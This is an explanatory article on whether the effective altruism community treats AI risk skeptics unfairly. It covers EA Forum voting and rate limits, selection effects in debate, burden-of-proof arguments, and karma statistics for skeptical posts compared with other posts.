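# Claims that effective altruism penalises AI risk skeptics

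## Who the skeptics are and what they say happens to them

Effective altruism is a philosophical and social movement whose members use evidence and careful argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It grew out of a handful of groups in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area around 2010. Members first focused mostly on global health charities, such as those that hand out malaria nets, and later also on the welfare of farmed animals. Many also came to worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and much of that worry is now about advanced AI. They fear, roughly, that companies will build systems more capable than people, and that these systems will pursue goals nobody meant to give them and people will be unable to stop them.

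Some people in effective altruism are skeptical of AI risk. Some of these skeptics, including a few who have left the movement, say that the community penalises them for their doubts by demanding more proof from them, voting down what they write, and putting their friendships, grants and jobs at risk. Other members say this doesn't match what they see, since some skeptical essays have been very popular and the movement's funders have paid people to criticise it.

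Money raises the stakes of the dispute. The largest funder of effective altruist causes is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It long relied on the fortune of one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026), it is also the largest single funder of "meta" charities, which help indirectly, for example by raising money for other charities. It has begun to bring in other donors, and a few other grantmakers, including Longview Philanthropy, work in fields such as pandemics and AI risk. Still, someone who loses favour with the main funder has few others to approach. Much of the money that the community expects next is in the stock of the AI company Anthropic, according to *Most donors get risk wrong*, so the coming donors may well hold strong views on the question the skeptics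 raise.

Skeptics' arguments about AI risk also bear on how funding is divided. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) noted an apparent squeeze on global health grants in favour of AI and other long-term priorities, though its 2025 figure was a rough estimate.

### Kinds of skeptic

The EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, has a topic page called *AI risk skepticism*. The page narrowly defines the term as skepticism about arguments that advanced AI poses a catastrophic or existential risk. The posts that users have collected there cover a wider range of views, and people who agree on very little can end up under the same label.

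Timelines skeptics doubt that human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), will arrive soon. They include James Fodor, who wrote "Why I am Still Skeptical about AGI by 2030" (May 2025), and the pseudonymous writer titotal, who wrote a long critique of the forecasting models behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. A timelines skeptic can believe that AGI would be lethal but think there are decades left to prepare.

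Other writers doubt that AGI would cause a catastrophe, a view they could hold even if they expected AGI next year. Katja Grace set out counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk in October 2022. In 2024 Nora Belrose argued against "counting arguments", which infer danger from the many ways an AI's goals could turn out badly.

Other skeptics accept that the risk is real but think the movement spends too much on it. They may doubt that more money would reduce the risk, or think that malaria nets and cage-free campaigns do more good per dollar. In 2024, one user asked, "Are AI risks tractable?" Another suggested in a title in 2022 that AI risk perhaps shouldn't affect "your life plan all that much".

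An AI risk skeptic, in this dispute, is anyone who doubts either that advanced AI poses a large risk of catastrophe or that it deserves the priority effective altruism gives it. This group overlaps with timelines skeptics, who expect slow AI progress, but the two are not identical. Readers' bad treatment of someone who forecasts slow progress is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat someone who expects fast progress and a good outcome.

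Who counts as a skeptic also depends on who is applying the label. Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, wrote *The Precipice* (2020) to raise the alarm, and in it he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at one in ten. Today a person who gives 10% can count as a skeptic inside the community, where others say 50% or 90%, although the figure sounds extreme to outsiders. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, whose estimate is around 10%, is one example, and his 2023 post is among the best-known skeptical posts on the EA Forum. Liam Robins published an estimate of 2.76% in 2025, and that post is also on the forum's skepticism page.

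Some of the people who report on how skeptics are treated are insiders who share most of the community's assumptions. A newcomer who thinks the whole subject is a mistake may be treated worse than these accounts suggest. But insiders also risk losing friends and funding in the community, which a newcomer mostly doesn't have.

### How voting works on the EA Forum

Much of the public argument takes place on the EA Forum, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs. The Centre has also taken over EA Funds, a grantmaker whose Long-Term Future Fund supports work on AI safety. The Centre therefore moderates the forum where skeptics post and funds some of the people they disagree with. This isn't evidence of bias, but it helps explain why some critics see a low score on a Forum post and a lost grant as related worries.

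Every post and comment has a score, its karma, which is the sum of upvotes minus the sum of downvotes. A user can cast a normal vote with one click or a strong vote by holding the button down. How much either vote counts depends on the karma that the voter has already earned. These are some of the steps on the scale in EA Forum's *Vote strength*:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|--|--|--|
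| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Suppose twelve users with 1,000 karma each give a post a normal upvote, for 24 points, and three users with 10,000 karma strongly downvote it, for minus 27. Four voters in five liked the post and its score is minus 3. (The arithmetic works just as well in a skeptic's favour if the heavy votes go the other way.)

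Users have argued about this scheme for years. Its critics say it feeds groupthink because people who write what the majority likes earn karma, which gives them more influence over what the majority sees next. Its defenders answer that people with a long record of useful posts are better judges of quality, and that the users with the most voting weight often disagree with one another. Whether the weights hurt skeptics depends on whether high-karma users dislike skeptical posts more than low-karma users do. Outsiders can't check, because votes are private. Even administrators do not normally see who voted for what, according to the guide to norms that former Forum staff member Lizka Vaintrob first wrote.

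Under that guide, users should downvote a comment for a relevant error or for adding nothing to the conversation, and should keep strong downvotes for manipulation, serious breaches of the norms, or many factual errors and bad reasoning. They should not downvote a comment only because they disagree with it. Moderators will almost certainly ban anyone they catch mass-downvoting a user's posts because of who wrote them, or voting from several accounts. They have no practical way to catch someone who downvotes a single skeptical comment because its conclusion annoys them.

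Readers can show disagreement with a separate agreement vote, which doesn't affect a comment's karma or the order in which comments appear. A reader can therefore upvote a skeptical comment as useful and also mark it as wrong, so high karma with low agreement is a fairly good sign of tolerance. Agreement votes also count equally. Sarah Cheng, who leads the Forum team, explained in *All of Sarah Cheng's Comments + Replies*, the site's log of Cheng's remarks, that they have no strong version, though older guidance on the site describes one. The separation only works if voters judge usefulness and agreement separately, and some users have said that their two votes nearly always point the same way.

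The front page ranks posts by newness and score, so a post with low karma sinks quickly and gets fewer readers. The site also collapses comments whose scores fall far enough below zero. In 2025 Cheng announced that moderators could move a new user's post off the front page at their discretion, in roughly the cases where they would otherwise have downvoted it. A user named Jason pointed out that this was a problem for critics, who often post from new accounts to protect themselves and so look like new users.

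Low karma can also cost an author the right to post freely. In August 2025 the Forum adopted the automatic rate limits of LessWrong, a sister site devoted to reasoning and AI whose software it shares. A rate limit caps how often someone may write. The thresholds, which the moderator Raemon set out in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, work mainly from other people's votes on a user's last twenty posts and comments:

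- A user with less than 5 karma in total may write three comments a day and two posts a week.
- A user whose total is below zero may write one comment a day and one post a fortnight.
- A user with under 2,000 karma whose last twenty contributions sum to 1 or less goes back to three comments a day.
- At minus 5 over the last twenty, with at least four different downvoters, the cap is one comment a day.
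- The harshest cap, one comment a week, requires minus 30 over the past month, at least five downvoters and a negative total.

These were LessWrong's numbers in January 2025, and Cheng expected to adjust them for the Forum. Cheng said the rules were a response to a run of low-quality, AI-generated posts from new users, which has nothing to do with skepticism, but such rules can still affect people with unpopular views. The minimum number of downvoters is meant to stop one angry reader from silencing somebody, and Raemon conceded that it does this poorly. People who comment a lot pick up a few downvoters even when most readers like their work, so one more strong downvote may be enough to trigger a limit. A skeptic who answers every objection in a long thread runs this risk. Jason worried about "near-banning those with unpopular views" and proposed that about two-thirds of votes should be negative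 before anyone infers that the community wants less of a person. Moderators can also impose a limit by hand, as they did on a prolific skeptic in 2026.

### What the skeptics claim, and what would test it

Skeptics make four complaints. They say that they face a higher evidential bar, meaning that the community requires more support for their claims before taking them seriously. They also say that readers downvote their work for its conclusions, that they lose friends and standing because of their doubts, and that they lose funding or jobs for the same reason. The counterclaim to all four is that the community widely rewards skeptical work with karma, grants and prizes.

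Stories about skeptics alone can't settle any of these claims. People are rude to each other online, most grant applications fail, and many posts get little attention. Bad treatment of a skeptic shows asymmetry only if a comparable non-skeptic would have been treated better, and who counts as comparable depends on the claim.

Downvotes are hard to interpret, even though the scores are public, because a skeptical post has to be compared with posts of similar date, length, quality and author. The date matters partly because the site has grown and scores have drifted upward with it. The evidence about AI has also changed. An argument for slow progress that was reasonable in 2019 may have been contradicted by events by 2026, and low votes for it would then reflect a judgement about the world, whether or not that judgement was fair. Averaging the scores on the skepticism page would not solve the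 problem, because the page also includes replies to skeptics, such as a 2026 post titled "Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk".

Whether skeptics face a higher evidential bar is harder to measure. The right test would compare a skeptical argument with an equally speculative argument *for* catastrophe and count the objections readers raised to each. But the two camps disagree about which arguments are equally speculative, and that accounts for most of their dispute.

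The natural comparison for skeptics' social treatment is the treatment of people with other unpopular views, including people alarmed about AI risk. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development and is one of the Forum's most upvoted authors, reported in an exchange on Cheng's page "snobby discouragement" of everything she had written since she began that work. This is one person's account, and it came in a thread where Cheng was objecting to Elmore's own treatment of another user. But if pause advocates and skeptics both meet hostility, the penalty may fall on anyone whose views are far from the community's middle, or on anyone who argues in a certain tone, rather than on skepticism itself.

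Claims about funding and careers involve either refused grants or explicit threats. A refused grant is weak evidence of a penalty unless we know how similar applications from non-skeptics did, and funders rarely publish that information. If a funder tells someone that support will end because of a particular criticism, no such comparison is needed, because the funder has stated the reason. One well-documented threat of this kind would count for more than dozens of unexplained refusals.

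The counterclaim has to meet the same standard. A popular skeptical essay might have been more popular if it had reached the opposite conclusion, or it might have succeeded because its author was already well liked. Published essays are also not a fair sample of those that people wanted to write (a selection effect). If some critics stayed silent because they feared the consequences (a chilling effect), the published essays come only from people who were confident or secure enough to speak up.

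Both sides could also be right. Defending LessWrong's voting system in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, Raemon wrote that high-quality contrarian posts there usually get heavy upvotes, often more than high-quality posts that agree with the consensus. Low-quality contrarian posts get downvotes, while low-quality posts that agree with the consensus usually end up somewhat above zero. This is a moderator's impression rather than a count, and it concerns a different site. If the EA Forum works the same way, though, someone who spends months on a careful critique will do very well there, while someone who makes an ordinary skeptical comment will do worse than someone who makes an equally ordinary comment in agreement. Counting the most upvoted skeptical essays would miss the people who write ordinary skeptical comments.

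## Arguments that skeptical views get an unequal hearing

Skeptics could get a poor hearing in effective altruism even if nobody there treated them unfairly. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Nuño Sempere (2023) explained how this might happen while arguing against very high estimates of the danger, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. Sempere objected to long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts and to social pressure to agree. Sempere also argued that people hear a skewed selection of arguments, because a small and able community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous and no community has spent the same effort looking for arguments that it isn't.

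Sempere quoted a conversation among colleagues at Samotsvety, a forecasting group, in which one compared the AI risk debate with Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it, so even a fair-minded reader of both sides will tend to find the defenders better prepared. Similarly, the forecaster argued, someone who hears the case for AI danger and puts the chance at one in a million will move on to other work rather than spend years arguing against it. The forecaster worried most about losing people with relevant knowledge, such as neuroscientists who doubt that bigger neural networks will be enough, or engineers who find progress in their own field slow. Their objections might be weak and easy to answer when they leave, but might become much stronger with years of work.

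### Trammell's filter

Sempere pointed readers to *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, an earlier blog post by the economist Philip Trammell. Noosphere89 (2025) reposted its central passage on LessWrong under the same title. Trammell imagined people meeting an unusual claim, such as "Sikhism is true" or the claim that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money. They hear a first round of arguments, and each person judges its strength with a random error that averages out to zero across people. Those who aren't impressed enough leave, while the rest explain what still bothers them and hear a second round in reply, and so on.

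After a few rounds, most of the people who know the deeper arguments believe the claim, but they heard those arguments only because the earlier ones had persuaded them. Trammell argued that most people picked at random would be unpersuaded after hearing all the arguments.

Suppose the case for a claim has five steps, 80% of people accept each step, and accepting one step doesn't make a person more likely to accept the next. Of 1,000 people, 200 leave at the first step, then 160, 128, 102 and 82 at the later ones, which leaves 328 believers. About two-thirds of the public reject the case. Yet 410 people heard the fifth step, so a believer can truthfully report that 80% of those who heard the whole argument agree with it. Whichever step a particular skeptic rejected, 80% of the people who considered it accepted it, so each skeptic's objection looks idiosyncratic. Sempere had heard people confident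 in their worries about AI describe this experience. They said that newcomers each had their own reason for disagreeing and that it took a separate conversation to persuade each one.

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reported how the blog's readers rated each step in the case for AI risk after reading persuasive essays. Their doubts clustered on two claims, that human-level AI would come soon and that it would then improve very fast. They objected less than the author had expected to the claims that AI would eventually become superintelligent and that a war with it would go very badly for people. Such clustering gives skeptics a shared objection to develop and shows believers where their case needs work. But if skeptics leave, the people who remain are all believers, even when everyone who left did so at the same step.

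The filter may even favour movements with a weak step near the beginning. Noosphere89 quoted the writer 1a3orn, who compared such movements to advance-fee scams, in which an implausible opening email puts off doubtful recipients so that the scammer doesn't waste time on them. A movement that loses its critics early will face fewer objections to its later claims, and an abrasive leader can have the same effect. 1a3orn added that nobody has to intend this.

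### Ten times the hours

Unequal effort also skews which arguments get found, no matter who is listening. As another invented example, suppose the case for AI danger and the case against it each have 20 undiscovered arguments, all strong and equally good. Each side finds half of its remaining arguments with every 1,000 hours of work. The worried side always works ten times as many hours as the skeptics.

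| Hours, worried side | Hours, skeptics | Arguments found for danger | Arguments found against |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 20 |

The example assumes that the two cases are equally good, but in the first row a fair-minded reader finds ten strong arguments for danger and about one against. Rebuttals widen the gap. If a good one takes 20 hours to write, the worried side can easily answer the one skeptical argument, but the skeptics would need 200 hours to answer the other ten, which is twice the time they have. The reader then sees ten unanswered arguments for danger and one answered argument against it, and reasonably but wrongly concludes that the case for danger is far stronger.

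The lower rows show how the advantage could fade, and a commenter on Sempere's essay thought it largely had. The commenter argued that the field is now old, and that extra effort matters much less in finding the thousandth argument than the tenth. In the commenter's view, skeptics may even have put in more effort in total, but it was shallower, good enough to win a casual argument or fill an editorial. This reply works if arguments about AI run out. To the extent that new systems keep raising new questions, the top row applies again to each one, and the side with more full-time staff gets to it first.

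Arguments found through a one-sided search still provide some evidence, because convincing arguments for false claims are often hard to build, as dkl9 (2023) pointed out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*. Suppose a determined advocate could build a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Hearing such a case should then move a reader from 50% to 60% confidence, a small but real change. Some readers already discount arguments for this reason. One, who put the risk at about 5%, told Sempere that they found the worried experts persuasive and then lowered their estimate for the reasons in the essay. Such readers shouldn't lower it again for the same reasons.

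### Why so much of the criticism is bad

Raemon, the LessWrong moderator, had a different objection to Trammell. In a comment on Noosphere89's post, Raemon recalled reading replies to the case for AI risk over about four years, including some by the economist Robin Hanson, and finding that they didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Raemon took the critics' opinion less seriously because they had engaged with the arguments badly. Raemon thought some more recent critics had done better, though none had shown that the risk was small. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for the view it criticises, but thought selection was so strong that anyone can learn only a limited amount from arguments.

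*Motivation gaps* (titotal, 2024), an EA Forum post that earned 219 karma, argues roughly that bad criticism is weaker evidence against the critics' view if it would appear whether or not they were right. titotal is an AI risk skeptic but concedes that much criticism of effective altruism is hostile or lazy. The post first gives the example of Dave, who has never thought about God. Two polite missionaries visit him with brochures and good answers. Dave waits to hear from atheist missionaries before deciding, but none come. He looks online, finds an atheist forum full of crude jokes, and concludes that God is probably real. A student called Emily has a similar experience with AI risk. She meets well-prepared researchers on one side and insults on the other, and takes a job in AI policy.

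Dave and Emily both overlook how belief affects people's motives. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has an obvious reason to recruit, raise money and prepare answers to objections, while someone who thinks it won't has no particular duty to do any of this and usually considers another problem more urgent. titotal estimated funding for AI safety at about half a billion dollars and the number of organisations devoted to skepticism at roughly zero. Swoboda and colleagues (2025) noted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that skepticism about existential risk from AI had appeared widely in the media but had received little rigorous treatment.

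Those who write criticism anyway tend to have another motive that affects what they write. People who think the movement is dangerous write angrily, those who find it funny write jokes, and political opponents leave out whatever helps the other side. The critic titotal admitted disliking some of the movement's leading figures and enjoying the debunking.

Good criticism also takes a long time to write. The philosopher David Thorstad commented that writing anything good about effective altruism had taken at least a year, in a research job that left half of Thorstad's research time for the subject. Few people will spend that long on an idea they consider mistaken. Another commenter, Rebecca, doubted that a thoughtful opinion piece needs years of study. That seems right, but opinion pieces are unlikely to persuade a reader like Emily.

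titotal suspected that the movement's attention made the problem worse. A hostile magazine article by the philosopher Leif Wenar had just set off a mass of discussion and a reply from the well-known blogger Scott Alexander. Around the same time, Thorstad's careful paper against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving AI will rapidly leave human intelligence far behind, drew modest upvotes and a few comments. This is only one pair of examples, and people tend to answer an attack on their whole movement more readily than a technical paper. But a critic who wanted readers could easily have drawn titotal's conclusion, that it pays to be "flashy and hostile".

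Insiders criticise more politely than outsiders, but titotal didn't think their criticism was enough. As AI takes up more of the movement, people who doubt its importance drift away, even if others treat them kindly. Many of those who stay have jobs, friends and partners in the movement, and may find it hard to consider that, in titotal's words, "all my friends should be fired".

Some readers doubted that motivation explains so much. The user Larks thought that good work on both sides comes from people who care about getting things right, and that more money wouldn't have made angry critics careful. Larks also recalled that for years people lost money and social standing by warning about existential risk. Another user, Jason, offered a narrower version of titotal's claim, in which motivation is necessary for careful work but doesn't guarantee it. Larks's objection doesn't refute that version,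 which is enough to explain a shortage of careful skeptics.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that AI companies have an immense financial interest in keeping worries about existential risk politically weak. titotal had anticipated this point with the example of climate change, where fossil fuel money paid for a large, polished literature on the wrong side. Industry money could close the gap in the volume of writing, but readers would have good reason to distrust the work it funded.

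### What the filter can't show

Sempere's colleagues said that selection affects true theories as well as false ones. The forecaster who brought up Christian apologetics also remembered the large online archives that defenders of evolution built to answer creationists. Those archives were lopsided too, even though evolution is true. titotal gave the example of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The people who were alarmed about them were more motivated than those who weren't, and they were right. People therefore can't tell which side is right from the fact that a debate is lopsided, but they have less reason to be confident just because their own side keeps winning the arguments. The forecaster suggested looking instead at whether people move towards one view as they become better informed.

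The filter also isn't evidence that anyone mistreats skeptics. In the five-step example, everyone listens, thinks and leaves if the argument stops seeming worth their time. Two-thirds of them leave, even though nobody downvotes them or withholds a grant. People who cite the shortage of skeptical writing as a sign of hostility need to address this more innocent explanation.

Selection and mistreatment can still reinforce each other. People with mild doubts already have little reason to stay in the debate, so even a small penalty could drive them out. Members who take the shortage of good criticism as proof that none exists are also making a mistake that disadvantages skeptics, even if they are friendly to them. titotal proposed giving skeptics "somewhat unfair treatment" in their favour, so that when two articles are equally good, readers promote the skeptical one because it is rarer. Members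 who decline to give this extra help aren't penalising anyone.

A cleaner remedy is to recruit people regardless of their existing beliefs. titotal cited the Forecasting Research Institute, which paid superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, to study AI risk and discuss it with people who were worried. The superforecasters gave much lower estimates of the risk than insiders did. Paying people to stay avoids Trammell's filter, since they don't leave when they get bored. They could still be wrong about AI, because skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to unprecedented events.

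### Who bears the burden of proof

Some of the scrutiny that skeptics resent may be justified. A claim that conflicts with a lot of evidence needs more support than one that fits it, so applying the same standard to every claim can mean asking for more evidence for some than for others. Suppose an argument is ten times as likely to look convincing if its conclusion is true as if it is false. Finding it convincing should raise a reader's confidence in the conclusion from 50% to 91%, but only from 1% to 9% for a reader who starts out doubtful. The second reader can fairly ask for more evidence.

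Both camps can accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and still disagree about which of them is making the extraordinary claim. Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, accepted the rule in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) but argued that "transformative AI in the next few decades" is less extraordinary than it sounds. (The term means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, for instance by automating scientific research.) In *Epistemics*, a Reflective Altruism blog series, Thorstad wrote that several claims are implausible from the start and need strong support, including the claim that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk that people can do something about.

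Thorstad also objected to a common reply, the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone defending a strong claim about the future falls back on saying that it surely has some real chance of being true. When the stakes include human extinction, a modest chance can seem like enough. In the comments on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one user wrote that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade was more than enough to justify the movement's work on it. Another replied that this could be dangerously wrong, because the money might otherwise go to nuclear disarmament and because some proposals made in the name of safety, such as deliberately racing China, could increase the risk.

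Much of the dispute over standards of evidence comes down to this exchange. If a 10% chance justifies the spending, a skeptic can't win just by showing that the arguments for danger are shaky, since the chance could easily still be 10%. The skeptic has to show that the chance is tiny or that the spending doesn't help, and both are much harder. Skeptics see this as a double standard, while believers see it as ordinary expected-value reasoning, the same kind that leads people to insure their houses.

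The burden of proof can also shift as evidence comes in. In a January 2026 discussion of *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, one participant argued that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade when progress has already been surprising and experts are worried than in a decade without those signs. The user fergusq replied that the past decade's progress only feels rapid, because most of the innovations behind it, such as neural networks, are older. But what people can build with those ideas matters more than how old they are, and AI systems became far more capable over that decade.

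### Trusting people who were right before

Another defence of unequal scrutiny is that people who have been right before deserve more trust. Dylan Matthews (2026), a former skeptic, made this case in *The AI people have been right a lot*. Matthews attended an effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015, was taken aback by how much of it concerned AI, and wrote a Vox article warning that speculation was distracting a movement that could do great good for poor people and animals. Eleven years later, Matthews thought this had clearly been a mistake. The mistake came partly from assuming that mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already have reacted if AI mattered so much, and partly from a dislike of anything that seemed futuristic.

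Matthews now trusts the people who predicted transformative AI more than a decade ago "much, much more", but calls this a blunt heuristic. As support, the essay cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, mostly erring by underestimating how much AI companies would earn. It also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. When Matthews wrote, investment that year was on track to reach $650–700 billion. The essay discloses that Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, which is a professional tie to the community it praises.

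These are examples of people who did well, and the essay includes no score of the community's forecasts as a whole. Matthews also mentions the Extropians, an earlier circle of technological enthusiasts, as a case where this style of speculation went badly wrong. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, which examines a prominent AI doubter's forecasts, Dan Luu recalls an earlier review of well-known futurists that found them generally wrong in both their predictions and their reasoning. Luu draws a narrower lesson than Matthews, that people who call something impossible when it is already happening are probably wrong.

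That lesson counts against skeptics who doubted that AI would become very capable, and several of them have changed their minds. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described updating "hard" once the evidence came in, then taking a job at OpenAI to work on AI safety.

AI progress has less bearing on doubts about catastrophe. In 2023 Sempere gave about a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking AI would become feasible by 2070, and about a 10% chance of doom, which implies roughly a 25% chance of doom if such AI arrives. If AI progress convinced Sempere that it would certainly arrive, and nothing else changed, the 10% should rise to about 25%. But a skeptic who always assumed that such systems were coming, and put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, would have little reason to change that estimate because of faster progress alone.

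Changing that 2% would require evidence about how AI systems behave and whether people can control them. Sempere noted that many early arguments were about AI quite unlike modern neural networks, and wasn't sure which of the old fears still applied. The commenter who thought the field was old enough to have run short of new arguments replied that neural networks make the danger worse, because their builders have so little control over what happens inside them. A good record of forecasting revenue and investment doesn't help much in deciding between these views. Matthews described the 2015 mistake as a failure to take AI seriously, not as a failure to adopt any particular estimate of its dangers.

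Skeptics who think the movement spends too much on AI can also concede the point about capability and keep their main objection. One such skeptic, who had once thought AI a "nothingburger", commented on Matthews's essay that the AI safety community had been right, or even too cautious, about the pace of progress. The commenter still doubted that the community's work had made AI any safer, and suspected that companies would have done much of it anyway to make their products reliable. Others replied with examples, including research into how models work internally and new institutes that test them. Its members' success at predicting AI progress is poor evidence of whether those things would have happened without the movement.

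## How the Forum votes on skeptical posts

The best-known skeptical posts have received very high karma. In September 2026 the EA Forum's page on AI risk skepticism listed 186 posts, led by Sempere's essay with 442 karma. Lukas Trötzmüller's account of why some effective altruists doubt the case for AI safety had 293, Katja Grace's counterarguments had 287, and titotal's critique of *AI 2027* had 286. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later helped write *AI 2027*, earned 216 in 2022 for a post about his hesitation to accept high estimates of near-term risk. Vasco Grilo earned 202 for announcing a €10,000 bet that AI would not kill everyone by the end of 2027, and James Fodor earned 134 for doubting that AGI would arrive by 2030.

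Sometimes a critique outscores its target. The EA Forum's *AI forecasting* page shows 51 karma for the post that brought *AI 2027* to the Forum and 97 for a reply defending it against titotal, whose critique has 286. (The 51 is a little unfair to *AI 2027*, since that post was a link to a website many readers had probably seen already.)

One of the highest-scoring critiques is not listed on the skepticism page. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued that people were deferring too much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, given Yudkowsky's mixed record of dramatic predictions. The post scored 291 and drew 194 comments. Garfinkel was not denying that AI is dangerous, so the score doesn't clearly show that the Forum rewards skepticism. But it is some evidence against the claim that the Forum protects its most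 alarmed thinkers from criticism.

### The bottom of the list

Six posts on the skepticism page had scores below zero and three had exactly zero. The lowest, at minus 17, was a call to join animal rights actions and had nothing to do with AI risk. Another, at minus 3, warned about the dangers of AI agents interacting with one another. The other four look like real skepticism:

- Toni Muendel's "AGI Isn't Close", from December 2022, had minus 8.
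- "The Dissolution of AI Safety", by the longtime rationalist blogger Roko, had minus 7.
- Julian Nalenz's argument that misaligned AGI won't lead to mass killings had minus 3.
- Oscar Davies's "AI 2027 Misrepresents Scientific Reports", from July 2026, had minus 2.

Apart from Roko, these authors are not well known. More often, an unsuccessful skeptical post gets very few points. In January 2023, two weeks before Sempere's essay appeared, a user called Lixiang asked whether the community was overemphasising AI alignment, and the post ended up with 1 point. Noah Birnbaum's "Against AI As An Existential Risk" got 6 points in 2024.

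Davies and titotal both criticised *AI 2027*, in posts whose scores differ by 288 points. Titotal's post takes about 40 minutes to read and appeared within three months of the scenario, while Davies's takes two minutes and appeared more than a year later. Given those differences, the gap in scores shows little except that criticising a popular forecast doesn't guarantee either a high score or a low one.

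### Skeptical posts against other AI posts

The forecasting page is a reasonable comparison for judging whether these scores are high or low, because it covers much of the same ground. The skepticism page has 158 posts from January 2022 to April 2026, with a median score of 38. The forecasting page has 316 posts from the same period that are neither on the skepticism page nor obviously skeptical from their title and author, with a median score of 25.

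Scores have changed a lot over time, so it is safer to compare one year at a time:

| Year | Posts on skepticism page | Median karma | Other forecasting posts | Median karma |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 2022 | 25 | 53 | 78 | 29 |
| 2023 | 28 | 50.5 | 76 | 45.5 |
| 2024 | 25 | 43 | 38 | 21 |
| 2025 | 60 | 21.5 | 90 | 19 |
| 2026, to April | 20 | 25 | 34 | 28 |

Posts on the skepticism page did better than the others in 2022 and 2024, and about as well in the remaining years. Two other topic pages give similar results. On the EA Forum's *AI takeoff* page, which is about how AI might come to exceed human abilities, nine posts that also carry the skepticism label have a median of 47, compared with 30 for the other 43. The first 137 non-skeptical posts on the *AI safety* page, mostly from 2022 to 2024, have a median of 32, compared with 49.5 for the skepticism page in those three years.

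These figures probably overstate how well skeptical posts do, because users are more likely to label a post that people have read and discussed. The forecasting page contains 13 skeptical posts that nobody had put on the skepticism page, seven of them by Yarrow Bouchard, who often argues that AGI is not close. The 13 posts have a median of 19. Ten of them date from 2025, and adding those to that year's skeptical posts lowers the median from 21.5 to 20.5, close to the comparison group's 19. Other skeptical posts that drew little attention may be missing from both pages.

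Some of the page's high-scoring posts are also by opponents of skepticism. Matthews's essay has 180 karma there, and a post by the pause campaigner Holly Elmore has 128. The comparison group includes job advertisements and notices of forecasting tournaments, which usually get little karma and so lower its median. A better comparison would use only posts that argue for something.

Together, those corrections might erase the skeptics' lead or even turn it into a small deficit. But these numbers are hard to reconcile with a large penalty on the typical skeptical post. Some posts arguing for danger have also done badly. "The Basic Case For Doom", by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, got 14 karma in September 2025. A few weeks later, Bouchard's "AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely" got 24.

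Posts on the skepticism page were about as likely as other posts to score very high or very low. About 13% scored over 100, against 12% of the others, and 20% scored under 10, against 17%. Raemon described a pattern on LessWrong where careful dissent does very well and mediocre dissent does worse than mediocre agreement. If the Forum worked that way, skeptical posts would have more very high scores and more very low ones, which medians might not show.

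The groups differ more in how many posts scored below zero. Three skeptical posts in the period had negative scores, compared with only one of the 316 others, a group twice as large. Raemon's account predicts this difference, but four posts are very few. If those four had been divided between the groups by chance, three or more would have been skeptical about one time in nine.

### Four explanations for a gap between skeptics

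Scores vary widely between skeptics. The table covers four who have at least ten posts on the skepticism page, and adds Bouchard's 20 most recent posts on any subject as of October 2026.

| Author and posts | Number | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| titotal, skepticism page | 13 | 31 | 59 | 286 |
| Vasco Grilo, skepticism page | 21 | 9 | 29 | 202 |
| Yarrow Bouchard, skepticism page | 11 | 8 | 19 | 56 |
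| James Fodor, skepticism page | 10 | 3 | 17 | 134 |
| Yarrow Bouchard, latest posts | 20 | −7 | 14.5 | 56 |

Timing doesn't fully explain the gap between titotal's and Bouchard's scores. Ten of Bouchard's 11 posts on the skepticism page are from 2025, and titotal's four posts there from 2025 and 2026 all scored 58 or more. Bouchard's one negative score was for "EA 1.0 vs. EA 2.0", which, judging by its title, is about the movement rather than AI.

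Bouchard and titotal both doubt that AGI is close and criticise forecasts that it is, so their views on AI can't explain much of the gap. If readers simply voted against that conclusion, titotal's scores should have suffered as well. Bouchard's median of 19 on the skepticism page is the same as the median for non-skeptical forecasting posts in 2025. On this measure, Bouchard's posts have done about as well as an ordinary post on AI forecasting, and titotal's have done unusually well.

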